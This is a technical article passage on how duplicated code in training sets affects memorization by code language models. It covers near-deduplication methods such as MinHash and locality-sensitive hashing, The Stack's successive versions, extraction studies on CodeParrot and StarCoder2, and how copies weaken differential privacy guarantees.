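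These values have two limitations. First, they measure how detectable a passage is, and the models seldom reproduced the passages in full. When Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of a passage, its continuation had an average BLEU score of 0.175 after ten exact copies, far below the threshold of 0.75 for a near-verbatim match. The score was 0.062 after a single exact copy and 0.108 when nine of the ten copies had ten changed tokens, so altered copies made reproduction more likely, but the scores remained low. Second, the values come from small, already trained models that were briefly trained further, and they could differ for a large model trained from scratch.

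Fuzzy duplicates are common even in deduplicated data. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each and estimated that each had, on average, 4,000 more copies that differed from the original by no more than 14 edits. Removing every 50-token run that matched the original passage would still have left about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits. These passages were repeated unusually often, so the averages don't describe the whole dataset.

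### Several passes over the same data

Training on a corpus more than once also repeats everything in it, including files that have no copies. After four passes, a model has trained four times on a file that occurs once and twelve times on a file that occurs three times. Deduplication can't remove this kind of repetition because it comes from the training schedule.

Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a small model generated training passages, regardless of how many copies each had. Doubling the copies of a single passage seems to have a larger effect. If ten times as many copies make the model generate a passage 1,000 times as often, and the same rule holds for smaller increases, then doubling the copies makes it generate the passage about eight times as often. The comparison is rough because the figure of 1,000 is an average. But a larger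 effect makes sense, because extra copies increase the passage's share of training, while a second pass repeats all the other text too and leaves that share the same.

A second pass over the training data didn't always increase copying. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the share of copied tokens rose by 40% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and by 22% for the one trained without repeated runs of text, but fell by almost a fifth for the model trained on the original C4. The number of passes alone is therefore a poor guide to memorization, but a developer who reports that a file has no duplicates should also report how many times the model trained on it.

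### An example with 3 exact and 40 altered copies

The values for altered copies make it possible to estimate how much repetition an exact count misses. Suppose a training set contains a 100-token function that opens a database connection. Three copies are identical. Forty other programmers have each renamed a variable that occurs ten times in the function, and each has chosen a different name. Every altered copy then has ten changed tokens and is worth 0.65 of an exact one:

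3 + (40 × 0.65) = 29 effective copies

The total would be about 34 if each altered copy had five changed tokens, and about 11 if each had fifty. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the programmers changed, but even the lowest figure is more than three times the number of exact copies.

The calculation assumes that values measured on generated prose in a small model also apply to code. It also assumes that each of forty altered copies adds as much as each of nine did, although Shilov and colleagues never tested more than nine. Finally, it assumes that the copies are spread evenly through training and that the model makes only one pass over the data. With two passes, the model would train on the equivalent of 58 exact copies, although those wouldn't have the same effect as 58 copies in a single pass.

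The example also requires the programmers to choose different names. Renaming a variable changes the same positions in every copy, whereas the main experiment changed random ones. Shilov and colleagues found that changing the same positions each time made little difference as long as the new tokens varied. If all forty programmers had chosen the same new name, the training set would contain forty identical copies of the renamed version, and the model would be more likely to produce that version than the original.

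In the *Hubble* results, book passages with 4 copies were barely detectable, and those with 64 almost always were. An exact count of 3 would put the function near the first group, and an estimate of 29 would put it between the two. We can't use these results to estimate a probability for the function because they come from a different model and from prose, but they suggest that the altered copies could matter more than the exact ones.

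The altered copies would also matter more for deduplication. If the three identical functions are in three identical files, exact deduplication will delete two of the files, leaving one exact copy and forty altered ones. The estimate then falls from 29 effective copies to 27.

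## How training sets remove duplicates, from The Stack to its third version

Deleting identical files would barely reduce the repetition of that database function, so most makers of code datasets also look for nearly identical files. Removing them limits memorization and saves computation, and can also raise benchmark scores and keep test material out of the training data.

### Copies in both the training and the test data

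Researchers often test a model on part of a dataset that they left out of training. If the dataset contains copies, some test files will also be in the training data, and a model can score well on them by repeating what it memorized. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for this overlap in ten datasets. Their makers had already tried to remove identical files, but surplus near-duplicates still made up 5% to 69% of each dataset.

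In a collection called JavaScript-150k, the share was 21%, and after a random split about 24% of the test files would have a near-duplicate in the training data. Allamanis trained three models on this collection and scored each one with and without those test files:

| Model and task | Correct with the copied test files | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, next token | 55.1% | 49.1% |
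| Same network, names of variables and functions only | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| PHOG (not a neural network), text strings only | 43.9% | 25.6% |
| JsNice (not a neural network), variable names | 55.0% | 34.4% |

The overall score fell only slightly because most tokens are keywords and punctuation, which a model can predict without having seen the file. The largest drops were for names and text strings, which vary more between programs. Passwords and access keys in source code are usually text strings.

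If the copied files made up 24% of the test set, the neural network must have predicted about 46% of the names in them correctly to raise its total score from 8.6% without them to 17.7% with them. Some of that advantage may arise because many of the near-duplicates were configuration files, which would be fairly predictable anyway. But the gap widened as Allamanis made the network larger, as one would expect if it was memorizing the copied files.

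Assigning whole projects to either training or testing reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. In a large Java dataset, this cut the share of test files with a near-duplicate in training from 24% to 9%. Test questions can also leak into training data. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (Mou, 2023) reports that BigCode, an open research project on code models, had to retrain its models because someone had published the benchmark HumanEval in a GitHub repository. To avoid such leaks, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, excluded any code that shared a run of ten tokens with the benchmarks they planned to use.

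Allamanis also suggests keeping all the copies instead of deleting them, and dividing each one's weight in the training loss by the number of copies in its group. A hundred copies together would then count as much as one file. This weighting would preserve the small differences between near-duplicates, which may help a model learn. It should also reduce memorization, although Allamanis didn't test that.

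Some tools need the duplicates. JsNice, for example, restores meaningful variable names in obfuscated JavaScript. Its users often submit code that includes common libraries, so it needs to recognize copies of them.

### Removing identical files

Exact deduplication, which uses hashes to find identical files, is the simplest step. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenCoder* that nearly 75% of the files they collected from GitHub were exact duplicates. From each group of duplicates, they kept the file with the most stars and the latest commit.

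### Measuring how much two files overlap

Most large pipelines find near-duplicates among the remaining files with a method called MinHash, which Leskovec (2025) explains step by step in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets. The program first breaks each file into overlapping sequences of tokens, called shingles or n-grams. If each sequence has five tokens, the fragment `for p in prices : result` contains two sequences, `for p in prices :` and `p in prices : result`. A file of *n* tokens has *n* − 4 such sequences.

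The similarity of two files is then the Jaccard similarity of their sets of sequences, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. The two cases below assume that no sequence repeats within a file.

Suppose two 200-token files differ in one token near the middle. Each has 196 sequences, and the changed token belongs to five of them, so the files share 191. Each also has five of its own, which makes 201 in total:

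191 / 201 = 0.95

With a typical threshold of 0.7, the program treats the files as near-duplicates and keeps only one.

Now suppose two programmers paste the same 100-token function into files of 2,000 tokens that otherwise have nothing in common. The function contains 96 sequences, and each file has 1,996:

96 / (1,996 + 1,996 − 96) = 96 / 3,896 = 0.025

Both files stay, and so do both copies of the function. The same would happen if a thousand programmers had pasted it into a thousand unrelated files. Two files of equal length must share about 82% of their sequences to reach 0.7. Near-deduplication therefore does little about copied functions, most of which Golubev and Bryksin found in files that differ elsewhere. It also does little about license headers at the top of long files. Huang and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a separate step by deleting copyright notices, which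 appeared in more than 15% of their code files.

### Signatures and bands

Comparing every pair of files directly would take too long. The first version of The Stack started with 5.28 billion distinct files, which make about 14 billion billion pairs. At a million comparisons a second, comparing them all would take about 440,000 years.

MinHash first replaces each file with a short signature. The program uses a hash function to turn every sequence in a file into a number and keeps only the smallest number. Every sequence that occurs in either of two files has the same chance of producing the smallest number overall. The files' minimums match if the sequence that produces it occurs in both files, and differ otherwise. The probability of a match is therefore the number of sequences in both files divided by the number in either, which is the Jaccard similarity.

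One match is weak evidence that two files are similar, so BigCode's script repeats the process with 256 different hash functions. Each file, whatever its length, then has a signature of 256 numbers. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the files' similarity. If the true similarity is 0.7, the estimate will usually be within 0.06 of it.

There are still too many pairs of signatures to compare. The next step, locality-sensitive hashing, splits each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two files only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For files with similarity *s*, the probability of agreeing on a whole band is *s*ʳ. The probability of failing to do so in all *b* bands is (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ, so the probability that the program compares the files is

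1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

Leskovec uses 20 bands of 5 numbers as an example:

| Similarity | Probability of comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

The two long files with a shared function would have about a one in five million chance of being compared. The program would miss about one in forty pairs with a similarity of 0.7. Longer bands make accidental comparisons rarer but also make the program miss more true near-duplicates. Adding more bands has the opposite effect.

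### Clusters and the file that remains

The program next links each pair of near-duplicates and treats every group of linked files as one duplicate cluster. Two files can be in the same cluster without being similar enough to be linked directly. Suppose files A, B and C have 200 tokens each. A differs from B in six well-separated tokens, and B differs from C in six others, so both pairs have a similarity of 0.73. A and C differ in all twelve tokens and have a similarity of only 0.53, but their links to B put all three files in one cluster.

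The program keeps one file from each cluster, and the rules for choosing it vary. Huang and colleagues again preferred files with the most stars and the latest commit. According to Chopra's *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026), BigCode's local script keeps whichever file came first in its input. For The Stack v2, the dataset behind its StarCoder2 models, BigCode used a separate program that ranks files by license, then by stars, forks and the date of the latest revision.

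This choice can determine whether a model trains on a corrected file or one with a known flaw. Stars are an imperfect guide because they measure a whole project's popularity, and a popular project may contain an old copy of a library that a less popular project has updated.

### Small edits that keep a copy in the training set

A few scattered edits can take a short file below the threshold, because each changed token affects up to five sequences. The table below shows the approximate similarity between a 100-token file and a copy with randomly chosen tokens changed. The last column repeats Shilov and colleagues' measurements of how such copies affect memorization.

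| Tokens changed out of 100 | Similarity with 5-token sequences | Effect on memorization (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

As tokens in a copy change, its similarity to the original falls much faster than its effect on memorization. Four changed tokens lower similarity to just below 0.7, but such a copy would still have about four-fifths of the effect of an exact one. The memorization values come from prose, so the comparison is only approximate for code, though the gap is large.

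If each of the database function's three exact and forty renamed copies were its own file, a program that enforced a similarity threshold of 0.7 would keep all forty renamed versions, because each differs from the others in ten tokens. Near-deduplication would then remove no more copies than exact deduplication, and the training set would still contain the equivalent of 27 exact copies. If the function were instead part of a 2,000-token file that was otherwise the same in every project, the similarity would be about 0.95 and only one file would remain.

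Semantic duplicates are even harder to catch this way, since they may have hardly any 5-token sequences in common.

### Settings chosen for benchmark scores

BigCode chose its settings mainly by training models on data deduplicated in different ways and comparing their benchmark scores. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on several subsets of its Python code, and near-deduplication improved the results in every experiment. It also reduced the first release from 3.1 terabytes of code to 1.5 terabytes, the size given in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*.

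That version used single tokens rather than sequences of five and set the threshold at 0.85. Single tokens are better at catching duplicates with renamed variables. If a function contains 40 different tokens and someone renames one variable throughout, the two versions share 39 of 41 tokens, a similarity of 0.95. But the method ignores token order, and Mou found that it grouped many files that were not really similar. A program then had to check each match.

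For SantaCoder, a later model, BigCode switched to 5-token sequences and lowered the threshold to 0.7. Chopra reports that this removed a further 16% to 20% of files. BigCode also stopped checking the matches, because longer sequences produced fewer false ones and it could tolerate losing some files by mistake. According to Mou, these stricter settings reduced a 6-terabyte dataset to 2.4 terabytes instead of 3, and benchmark scores rose again. Mou adds that BigCode had not yet found the point where removing more files would do harm. StarCoder2 kept the same sequence length and threshold.

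Better benchmark scores don't show that a model memorizes less. A model trained on deduplicated code might score higher because more of its training is on varied code, even if it can still reproduce the most copied passages. Lee and colleagues measured memorization directly and found that their deduplicated models emitted memorized text ten times less often, but they trained those models on English web text. The effect might differ for code, because much of its repetition consists of functions and headers inside files that near-deduplication keeps. An equivalent test would train two code models on the same collection, one with near-duplicates and one without, then compare how much of the training data each could reproduce.

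Pipelines that use the same method can differ greatly in which duplicates they find. Huang and colleagues report using 16 bands of 128 numbers each. With these settings, the two 200-token files that differ in one token would have only about a 2% chance of being compared, and a pair would need a similarity of nearly 0.98 to have an even chance. This may help explain why their near-deduplication step removed only 6% of files. If the two settings are swapped in the paper and the pipeline used 128 bands of 16 numbers, a pair would need a similarity of only about 0.72 to have an even chance.

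### Whole repositories or single files

File-level deduplication can leave gaps in a project. If fifty projects contain the same networking library, deduplication keeps the library in one project and removes it from the other forty-nine, but leaves the code that calls the library. This is a problem for developers who want a model to learn how the files in a project work together.

Guo and colleagues therefore joined all the code in each repository into one long document and applied near-deduplication to those documents. This would remove the whole of a lightly edited fork, because it would still match its parent. But it would keep all the code in two unrelated projects that contain the same library. If the projects were the same size and the library made up a fifth of the code in each, their similarity would be only 0.11. Developers who deduplicate this way could remove nearly every fork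 and still train a model on hundreds of copies of a popular library.

Huang and colleagues found that file-level deduplication led to better benchmark results than repository-level deduplication, which they attribute to more varied data. It should also limit memorization better, because it removes whole-file copies even from otherwise unrelated projects. Repository-level deduplication has an advantage when a model needs to learn from complete projects, but it leaves more repetition of the files that programmers copy most.

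### The Stack v3

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released the third version of The Stack in 2026. It collected the code directly from GitHub, taking one snapshot of each repository's default branch, and finished on August 7, 2025. It downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars. The collection covers 224 million repositories.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
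|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent code | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Full collection | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-deduplication | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Share removed | 55% | 52% | 13% |
| Final training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |

The third version still uses 5-token sequences, 256 hash functions and a threshold of 0.7, but it compares files across all programming languages at once instead of handling each language separately, as version 2 did. It also checks the estimated similarity of candidate pairs, which the previous pipeline had stopped doing.

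Near-deduplication removed a much smaller share of version 3 than of the earlier versions. Checking the candidates probably accounts for some of the difference, and version 3 had fewer copies to begin with because it left out most forks. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, adds that a bug had made version 2 discard more files than intended. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that version 3 missed more near-duplicates. But version 3 likely keeps some files that the older pipeline would have deleted by mistake because they resemble others, though not enough to reach the threshold.

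The pipeline keeps the file from each cluster whose repository has the most stars. Ties go first to the repository with more forks, then to a file with a permissive license, and finally to the oldest repository. Quality filters account for most of the remaining reduction, to 15.9 terabytes. The training set groups files by repository. Hugging Face describes each entry as a full repository, but an entry lacks any file for which the pipeline kept a copy from another repository.

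A second release, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, keeps near-duplicates. It stores each distinct file once, with a list of all the repositories that contain it, and gives each file the number of its duplicate cluster, except for files too short to contain a single five-token sequence. Developers can use these numbers to choose which file to keep from each cluster, such as the newest, or to keep several.

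Researchers could also use this release to study memorization. They could look up how many repositories contain a file and how many near-duplicates it has, then train models on selections with different numbers of copies. The counts would be too low for files in forks that Hugging Face didn't download, and they wouldn't cover functions copied into otherwise different files. The file contents are also unchanged from GitHub, so they may include passwords and access keys that the pipeline tried to remove from the training set.

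### Thirty versions of the same file

The Stack v3 contains one version of each repository, but some newer datasets also include past changes. CommitPack, for example, contains the text before and after each of 57.7 million commits. Developers use such data to teach models how programmers edit code, but it also introduces a new source of near-duplicates, because a file edited thirty times may appear in thirty slightly different versions.

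Chopra measured this repetition in 306 randomly chosen public repositories in eight programming languages. All had at least 10 stars and 200 commits, so they were more active than most GitHub repositories. Chopra also studied a second group of 25 mature projects with much longer histories. Chopra calls a repository's history a pangenome, which is what text-indexing researchers call many near-identical variants of one text.

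| | Random sample | Mature projects |
|---|---|---|
| Size of all versions, relative to the current code | 19 times | 89 times |
| After exact deduplication | about 19 times | about 89 times |
| After near-deduplication at 0.7 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| After near-deduplication at 0.9 | 4.4 times | 5.8 times |
| Files whose current version remained (at 0.7) | 52% | 40% |

All figures are medians, and the near-deduplication results for mature projects come from only 10 of the 25. Few developers would train on every version of every file, but smaller selections also repeat a lot of text. In the mature projects, commits that changed a single file totaled 17.5 times the current code.

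Exact deduplication removes almost no file versions because each has its own hash. Yet in a typical repository from the random sample, only 8.7% of the text in a changed file was new, and in a mature project only 1.9%. Most of the rest was already in the previous version of the same file. A passage that no one edits is repeated in every version, so a model trained on the full history would train on it many times even if no other project had copied it.

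BigCode's deduplication script works well on this kind of repetition because successive versions usually overlap far more than the threshold requires. The versions it keeps mostly differ by large edits. But Chopra knows of no published dataset that uses near-deduplication this way.

The script is much worse at choosing which version to keep. It keeps the first one in its input, and Chopra supplied the versions in order of their hashes, which is unrelated to their dates. It discarded the current version of about half of the files. Keeping the newest version in each cluster instead retained the current version of 94% of files and increased the total size only from 2.0 to 2.1 times the current code in the random sample.

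Keeping the newest version is a sensible default for a dataset of complete files, because an older version may lack a bug fix or still contain a password that the programmer later deleted. But if a file has changed so much that its versions form two clusters, the program keeps one version from each, and the older one may still contain the password.

For datasets that teach editing, Chopra recommends keeping all the versions, since the model is supposed to learn the differences between them. The developer can instead limit the unchanged text around each edit. BigCode did this for StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2, by training 80% of the time on the edit and at most 32 lines around it.

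File histories also reintroduce overlap between training and test data. SWE-bench tests models on fixing real bugs from 12 Python projects, and the correct answers are the fixes the projects' programmers made. Once a fix is in a file, later versions usually keep it. Chopra examined 2,229 of these fixes and found that the added lines appeared in a median of 18 later versions of the files on the main branch, not counting exact copies of the corrected file. Deleting the corrected file by its hash would leave those versions in place.

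Near-deduplication would remove many of these versions, but keeping the newest one would often preserve the fix. Chopra therefore recommends a separate search for the lines of each fix in every version that could enter the training set. Searching after near-deduplication takes less computation because there is much less text to check, but if the one remaining version contains the fix, deleting it may remove the file from the dataset altogether. If the search runs first and every version with the fix is deleted, near-deduplication can then keep the newest version that still has the bug.

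## What CodeParrot repeats after identical files were removed

CodeParrot is an early code model whose developers removed identical files from its training data, but not near-duplicates. Its output therefore gives an idea of what a model can still memorize after exact deduplication. The model is now of historical interest. It has 1.5 billion parameters, writes only Python, and solved 3.8% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt.

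CodeParrot's developers began with about 22 million Python files from GitHub. They stripped the whitespace from each file, hashed the remaining text and kept one file for each hash. This and other filters, including one for files labeled as auto-generated, left about 5 million files. The training data still contained edited copies, as well as license headers and functions that programmers had pasted into otherwise different files.

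### 40,125 fragments in 20,000 outputs

In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2024), Yang, Zhao and colleagues had CodeParrot generate 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each, giving it only the start-of-text marker as a prompt. They then used Simian, a clone detector, to find runs of at least six lines that exactly matched the training data. Simian found 40,125 distinct fragments, and about 57% of the outputs contained at least one.

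The total depends on how much text the model generates. The researchers found 14,645 fragments in 5,000 outputs and more than 8 million in 10 million outputs. New fragments were still appearing at 10 million outputs, though more slowly, so 40,125 is not an estimate of everything CodeParrot had memorized.

Yang and colleagues had no reference model, so some of the matches may be predictable boilerplate rather than memorized code. The exact-match rule also misses a memorized function if the model changes a name every few lines.

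### Mostly licenses and imports

Yang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 381 fragments into categories by hand. They did the same for outputs that the model generated when prompted with a function definition from a file outside its training data, which is closer to how programmers use a coding assistant. A fragment can belong to several categories, because a license header is often followed directly by an import block.

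| Content of the fragment | No prompt | After a function definition |
|---|---|---|
| License or copyright notice | 216 | 222 |
| Import statements | 129 | 112 |
| Configuration | 38 | 52 |
| Docstrings (descriptions inside the code) | 30 | 50 |
| Method calls | 25 | 60 |
| Exception handling | 9 | 32 |

License text appeared in 57% of the unprompted sample. If that share holds for all 40,125 fragments, about 22,700 contain license or copyright text. Far fewer open-source licenses exist, so most of these fragments must be variants of the same few texts, with different names and years or different starting points. A count of distinct fragments therefore overstates how many different things the model had memorized.

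Without a prompt, the model starts as if at the top of a file, so it tends to produce headers. But license text was just as common when the prompt was a function definition, because the model often finished the function and then wrote a new header. The prompt had a larger effect on the rest of the code: fragments with method calls more than doubled, and those with exception handling more than tripled. The fragments also included sensitive data, such as a private key.

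### The effect of model size

CodeParrot-small has 110 million parameters and was trained on the same data as the larger CodeParrot model. Under the same conditions, it produced 23,574 distinct fragments, and the larger model produced 70% more. The longest fragment was 45 lines for CodeParrot-small and 60 for the larger model.

The larger model was hardly better at programming. It solved 3.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 3.6% for the smaller model. With ten attempts, the smaller model solved 8.0% and the larger one 6.6%.

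Some current models also reproduce public code at length. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), coding agents built 186 projects from specifications, each based on a public GitHub repository. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each produced 24 to 30 projects in which more than half of the 12-token sequences also occurred in the original repository, while eight other models produced no such projects. The paper doesn't report how many copies of each repository the models had trained on, so repetition may or may not explain the overlap.

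### What a correlation of 0.80 leaves out

Yang and colleagues counted how often each memorized fragment occurred in the training data and in CodeParrot's output. They ranked the fragments by each count, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. They conclude that removing duplicates could reduce memorization.

But the calculation covers only fragments that appeared in the output, so it can't give the chance that a fragment with a given number of copies will appear. Suppose the output contains 500 fragments that have 100 copies each in the training data and 500 that have two copies each. Each fragment in the first group appears about 20 times in the output and each in the second appears once, so the correlation is high. Suppose also that the training data contains 1,000 fragments with 100 copies and 100,000 with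 two. A fragment with 100 copies then has a 50% chance of appearing, and a fragment with two has a 0.5% chance. If the training data contained only 1,000 fragments with two copies, the chance would be 50% for both, but the correlation would be the same.

A newer study of general text models has the same limitation. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 unprompted outputs from a model called Comma, each containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data. In 40% of them, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied passage occurred at least 100 times in the training data, and in 18% they occurred only once. A model can evidently output a passage that occurs only once in its training data, but calculating the risk for such passages also requires knowing how many never appeared in the outputs.

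Like other comparisons of naturally occurring copies, the correlation also can't separate the effect of repetition from that of predictability, so the experiments with planted copies are better evidence of cause. CodeParrot's developers had already removed identical files, so any further reduction would have to come from removing near-duplicate files or repeated passages.

### Extraction rates for one, two and three copies

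*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) gives the rates missing from the CodeParrot study. The researchers fine-tuned BigCode's StarCoder2 models, training the finished models further on a smaller dataset. They counted how often each 300-token passage occurred in that dataset and selected 1,000 passages for each number of copies. After training on the dataset three times, they gave the models 100 tokens from each passage and checked whether they produced the next 50 exactly. The "before" figures below are the paper's final rates minus its reported gains.

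| Copies in the fine-tuning data | 3B model before | 3B model after | 15B model before | 15B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

A second copy raised the 3-billion-parameter model's final rate almost fivefold. Two copies is a small number by GitHub's standards, but training made three passes over the data, so the model trained on the duplicated content six times.

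Before fine-tuning, the models could already complete more of the heavily copied passages than of the less copied ones. Either those passages were more predictable, or the models had trained on other copies of them earlier. But predictability alone is unlikely to explain the final rates, because the gain from fine-tuning also grew with the number of copies. For the smaller model, the gain was 2.5 percentage points for one copy, 17 for two and 33 for three. This is still weaker evidence than randomly assigning the number of copies would give.

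The paper concludes that smaller models are more prone to extraction of fine-tuning data, but this is true only of passages with more than three copies. With one to three copies, the 15-billion-parameter model had both the higher extraction rate and the larger gain.

The researchers also tested Java passages with more than three copies in The Stack v2, the dataset on which BigCode had originally trained the models. Given a 250-token prompt, the largest model completed 54.9% of them. BigCode had already removed near-duplicate files, so these copies were presumably in files that differed elsewhere.

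Fine-tuning reduced this rate to 23.5%. Most of the loss came in the first pass over the new data, and having many copies did little to prevent it. The 3-billion-parameter model's completion rate fell from 69% to 6% for license passages and from 76% to 19% for dictionaries and other data tables. The license rate may have fallen because the new data had its own license headers, which the model then wrote instead. The older text hadn't necessarily disappeared from the models. The largest one completed only 15.5% of the passages from 100 tokens after fine-tuning, so a longer prompt still recovered some that the shorter one missed.

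### Older results from CodeGen and Pythia

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, extracted 47% of their test passages from CodeGen-Mono-16B, an early code model from Salesforce. They took passages only from Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub, and kept only those that a smaller CodeGen model could complete from 100 tokens. They then tested a range of models with 50 tokens. The 47% is therefore a rate for passages already known to be vulnerable, not the share of its training data that the model had memorized, and it can't show how the risk changes with the number of copies.

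The study offers some evidence about repeated training. Salesforce trained CodeGen on general text that included GitHub code, then on code in several languages, and finally on Python alone. The same Python file could appear in all three stages. The 2-billion-parameter model completed 7.7% of the passages after the first stage, 20.4% after the second and 30.3% after the third. Some of the increase may come from the model getting better at Python. The selection of passages also favored the final version, because the researchers had used it to choose them.

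Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared two versions of Pythia, a family of general text models, one trained on the original Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. Each test passage had at least five duplicates in the original Pile. The largest Pythia model they tested completed 72.8% of the passages when trained on the original data and 71.8% when trained on the deduplicated data. They suggest that the deduplication failed because it compared whole files and left repeated passages inside them. Another possible reason they cite is that Pythia's developers made about one and a half passes over the deduplicated data to make up for its smaller size.

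### Separating frequency from predictability

Passages that remained repeated account for most of what the deduplicated Pythia models memorized. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined every training sequence whose next 32 tokens these models could produce from the first 32. They sorted the sequences into three groups:

- **Recitation:** the sequence has at least six duplicates in the Pile.
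- **Reconstruction:** it follows a simple repeating or counting pattern, which a model could continue without having trained on that sequence.
- **Recollection:** it fits neither description.

At every model size, more than half of the sequences were recitation. Recollection grew from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, so rare text made up a larger share of what the larger models memorized. Code was more likely than prose to be in the reconstruction group, which supports the suspicion that some matches in code are only predictable patterns. But the researchers tested for just two kinds of pattern, and much of the code in the recollection group also followed templates.

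Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, measured frequency and predictability separately in a small dataset. They collected Python files from popular repositories created after the release of the models they planned to test. After exact deduplication, near-deduplication and other filters, 1,346 files from 25 repositories remained. They fine-tuned six code models on these files for six passes and tested them on 3,000 snippets of 100 tokens. The models had five attempts to reproduce the second half of each snippet, and close matches counted as well as exact ones. The researchers discarded any snippet that a model could already complete before fine-tuning.

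They measured how simple a snippet was by how well it compressed, because a compression program can shrink repetitive text more than varied text. A snippet with high gzip entropy compresses poorly.

| Factor | Odds ratio across all snippet types | Odds ratio across types of code |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the training data | 3.17 | 8.91 |
| Gzip entropy | 0.60 | 0.38 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that memorization becomes more likely as the factor increases, and one below 1 means it becomes less likely. Frequent snippets and easily compressed ones were therefore more likely to be memorized, even after near-deduplication. If a snippet had a 1% chance of being memorized, an odds ratio of 3.17 would raise the chance to about 3.1%, and one of 8.91 to about 8.3%.

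But the paper doesn't state whether these ratios refer to one more copy, a doubling or some other increase in frequency, so we can't use them to calculate the effect of a copy or to decide whether frequency matters more than simplicity. It is also unclear whether the analysis compared frequent and rare snippets of equal simplicity. If it didn't, some of the effect of frequency could come from common snippets being simpler. The results do show that near-deduplication left enough repetition inside the files for frequency to matter. License snippets had the highest memorization rate, but that rate is based on only about 20 snippets, or 0.7% of the test set.

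### When many copies make memorization harder to detect

Repetition may also interfere with tests for memorization. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks without knowing exactly what the models had trained on. They gradually changed each problem, by rewording its description or renaming variables in its code, and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive levels of change. They assumed that a model that had memorized an answer would fail abruptly after a small change, while one that had learned the general method would not.

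The highest score for code generation was about 0.8, for a StarCoder model on the APPS benchmark. That model's training data included APPS, so the test seems to detect some memorization. Many researchers had suspected that models had trained on CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes, and Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. But scores were below 0.1 on CVEFixes and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J. Djiré and colleagues interpret these low scores as a sign that the models had learned general patterns.

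Another explanation they mention is that a model may learn to tolerate small changes around a heavily duplicated item. This is plausible for code. If the training data contains forty versions of a function with different variable names, a model could complete a forty-first version and pass the test while repeating a memorized function. The study didn't count copies, so this remains a hypothesis. Still, a low score on a widely copied benchmark isn't good evidence that a model hasn't memorized it.

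### Differential privacy

Deduplication reduces how often a model trains on a passage. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. For any possible result, such as a model that outputs a certain password, the guarantee is

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

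A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is an allowance that should be very small. To provide this protection, the training procedure picks records at random, calculates the parameter change for each one, and scales down any change above a set limit. It then adds random noise to the total. The limit keeps any one record from having a large effect, and the noise hides much of the effect that remains.

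Catal and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with ε set to 10, 1 and 0.1. Even ε = 10, the weakest setting, greatly reduced memorization. The rate fell by about 70% for licenses, almost 100% for import statements and 20% for control flow, such as loops and conditions. These reductions vary widely, although the paper describes the protection as consistent across snippet types. The differences between the three settings were not statistically significant.

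The models' scores on programming tests didn't change significantly, which the researchers take as evidence that differential privacy preserves coding ability. But with only six models, their statistical test can detect a difference only if all six change in the same direction, so a moderate loss in some of them could easily have gone unnoticed. All six did become worse at predicting unfamiliar code from the same dataset when ε was 1 or 0.1.

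### How copies weaken the guarantee

The differential privacy guarantee applies to one record, but a copied passage is in several. Removing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing a passage copied into *k* records can change it by a factor of up to e^(*k*ε). With ten copies, a guarantee of ε = 1 weakens to ε = 10. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) applies the same rule to several records about one person.

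Suppose that a model trained without a certain password would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. The table below shows the highest chance that a guarantee of ε = 1 allows, ignoring δ:

| Records that contain the password | Total ε | Highest chance of producing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 3 | 3 | 20 in a million |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 20 | No limit |

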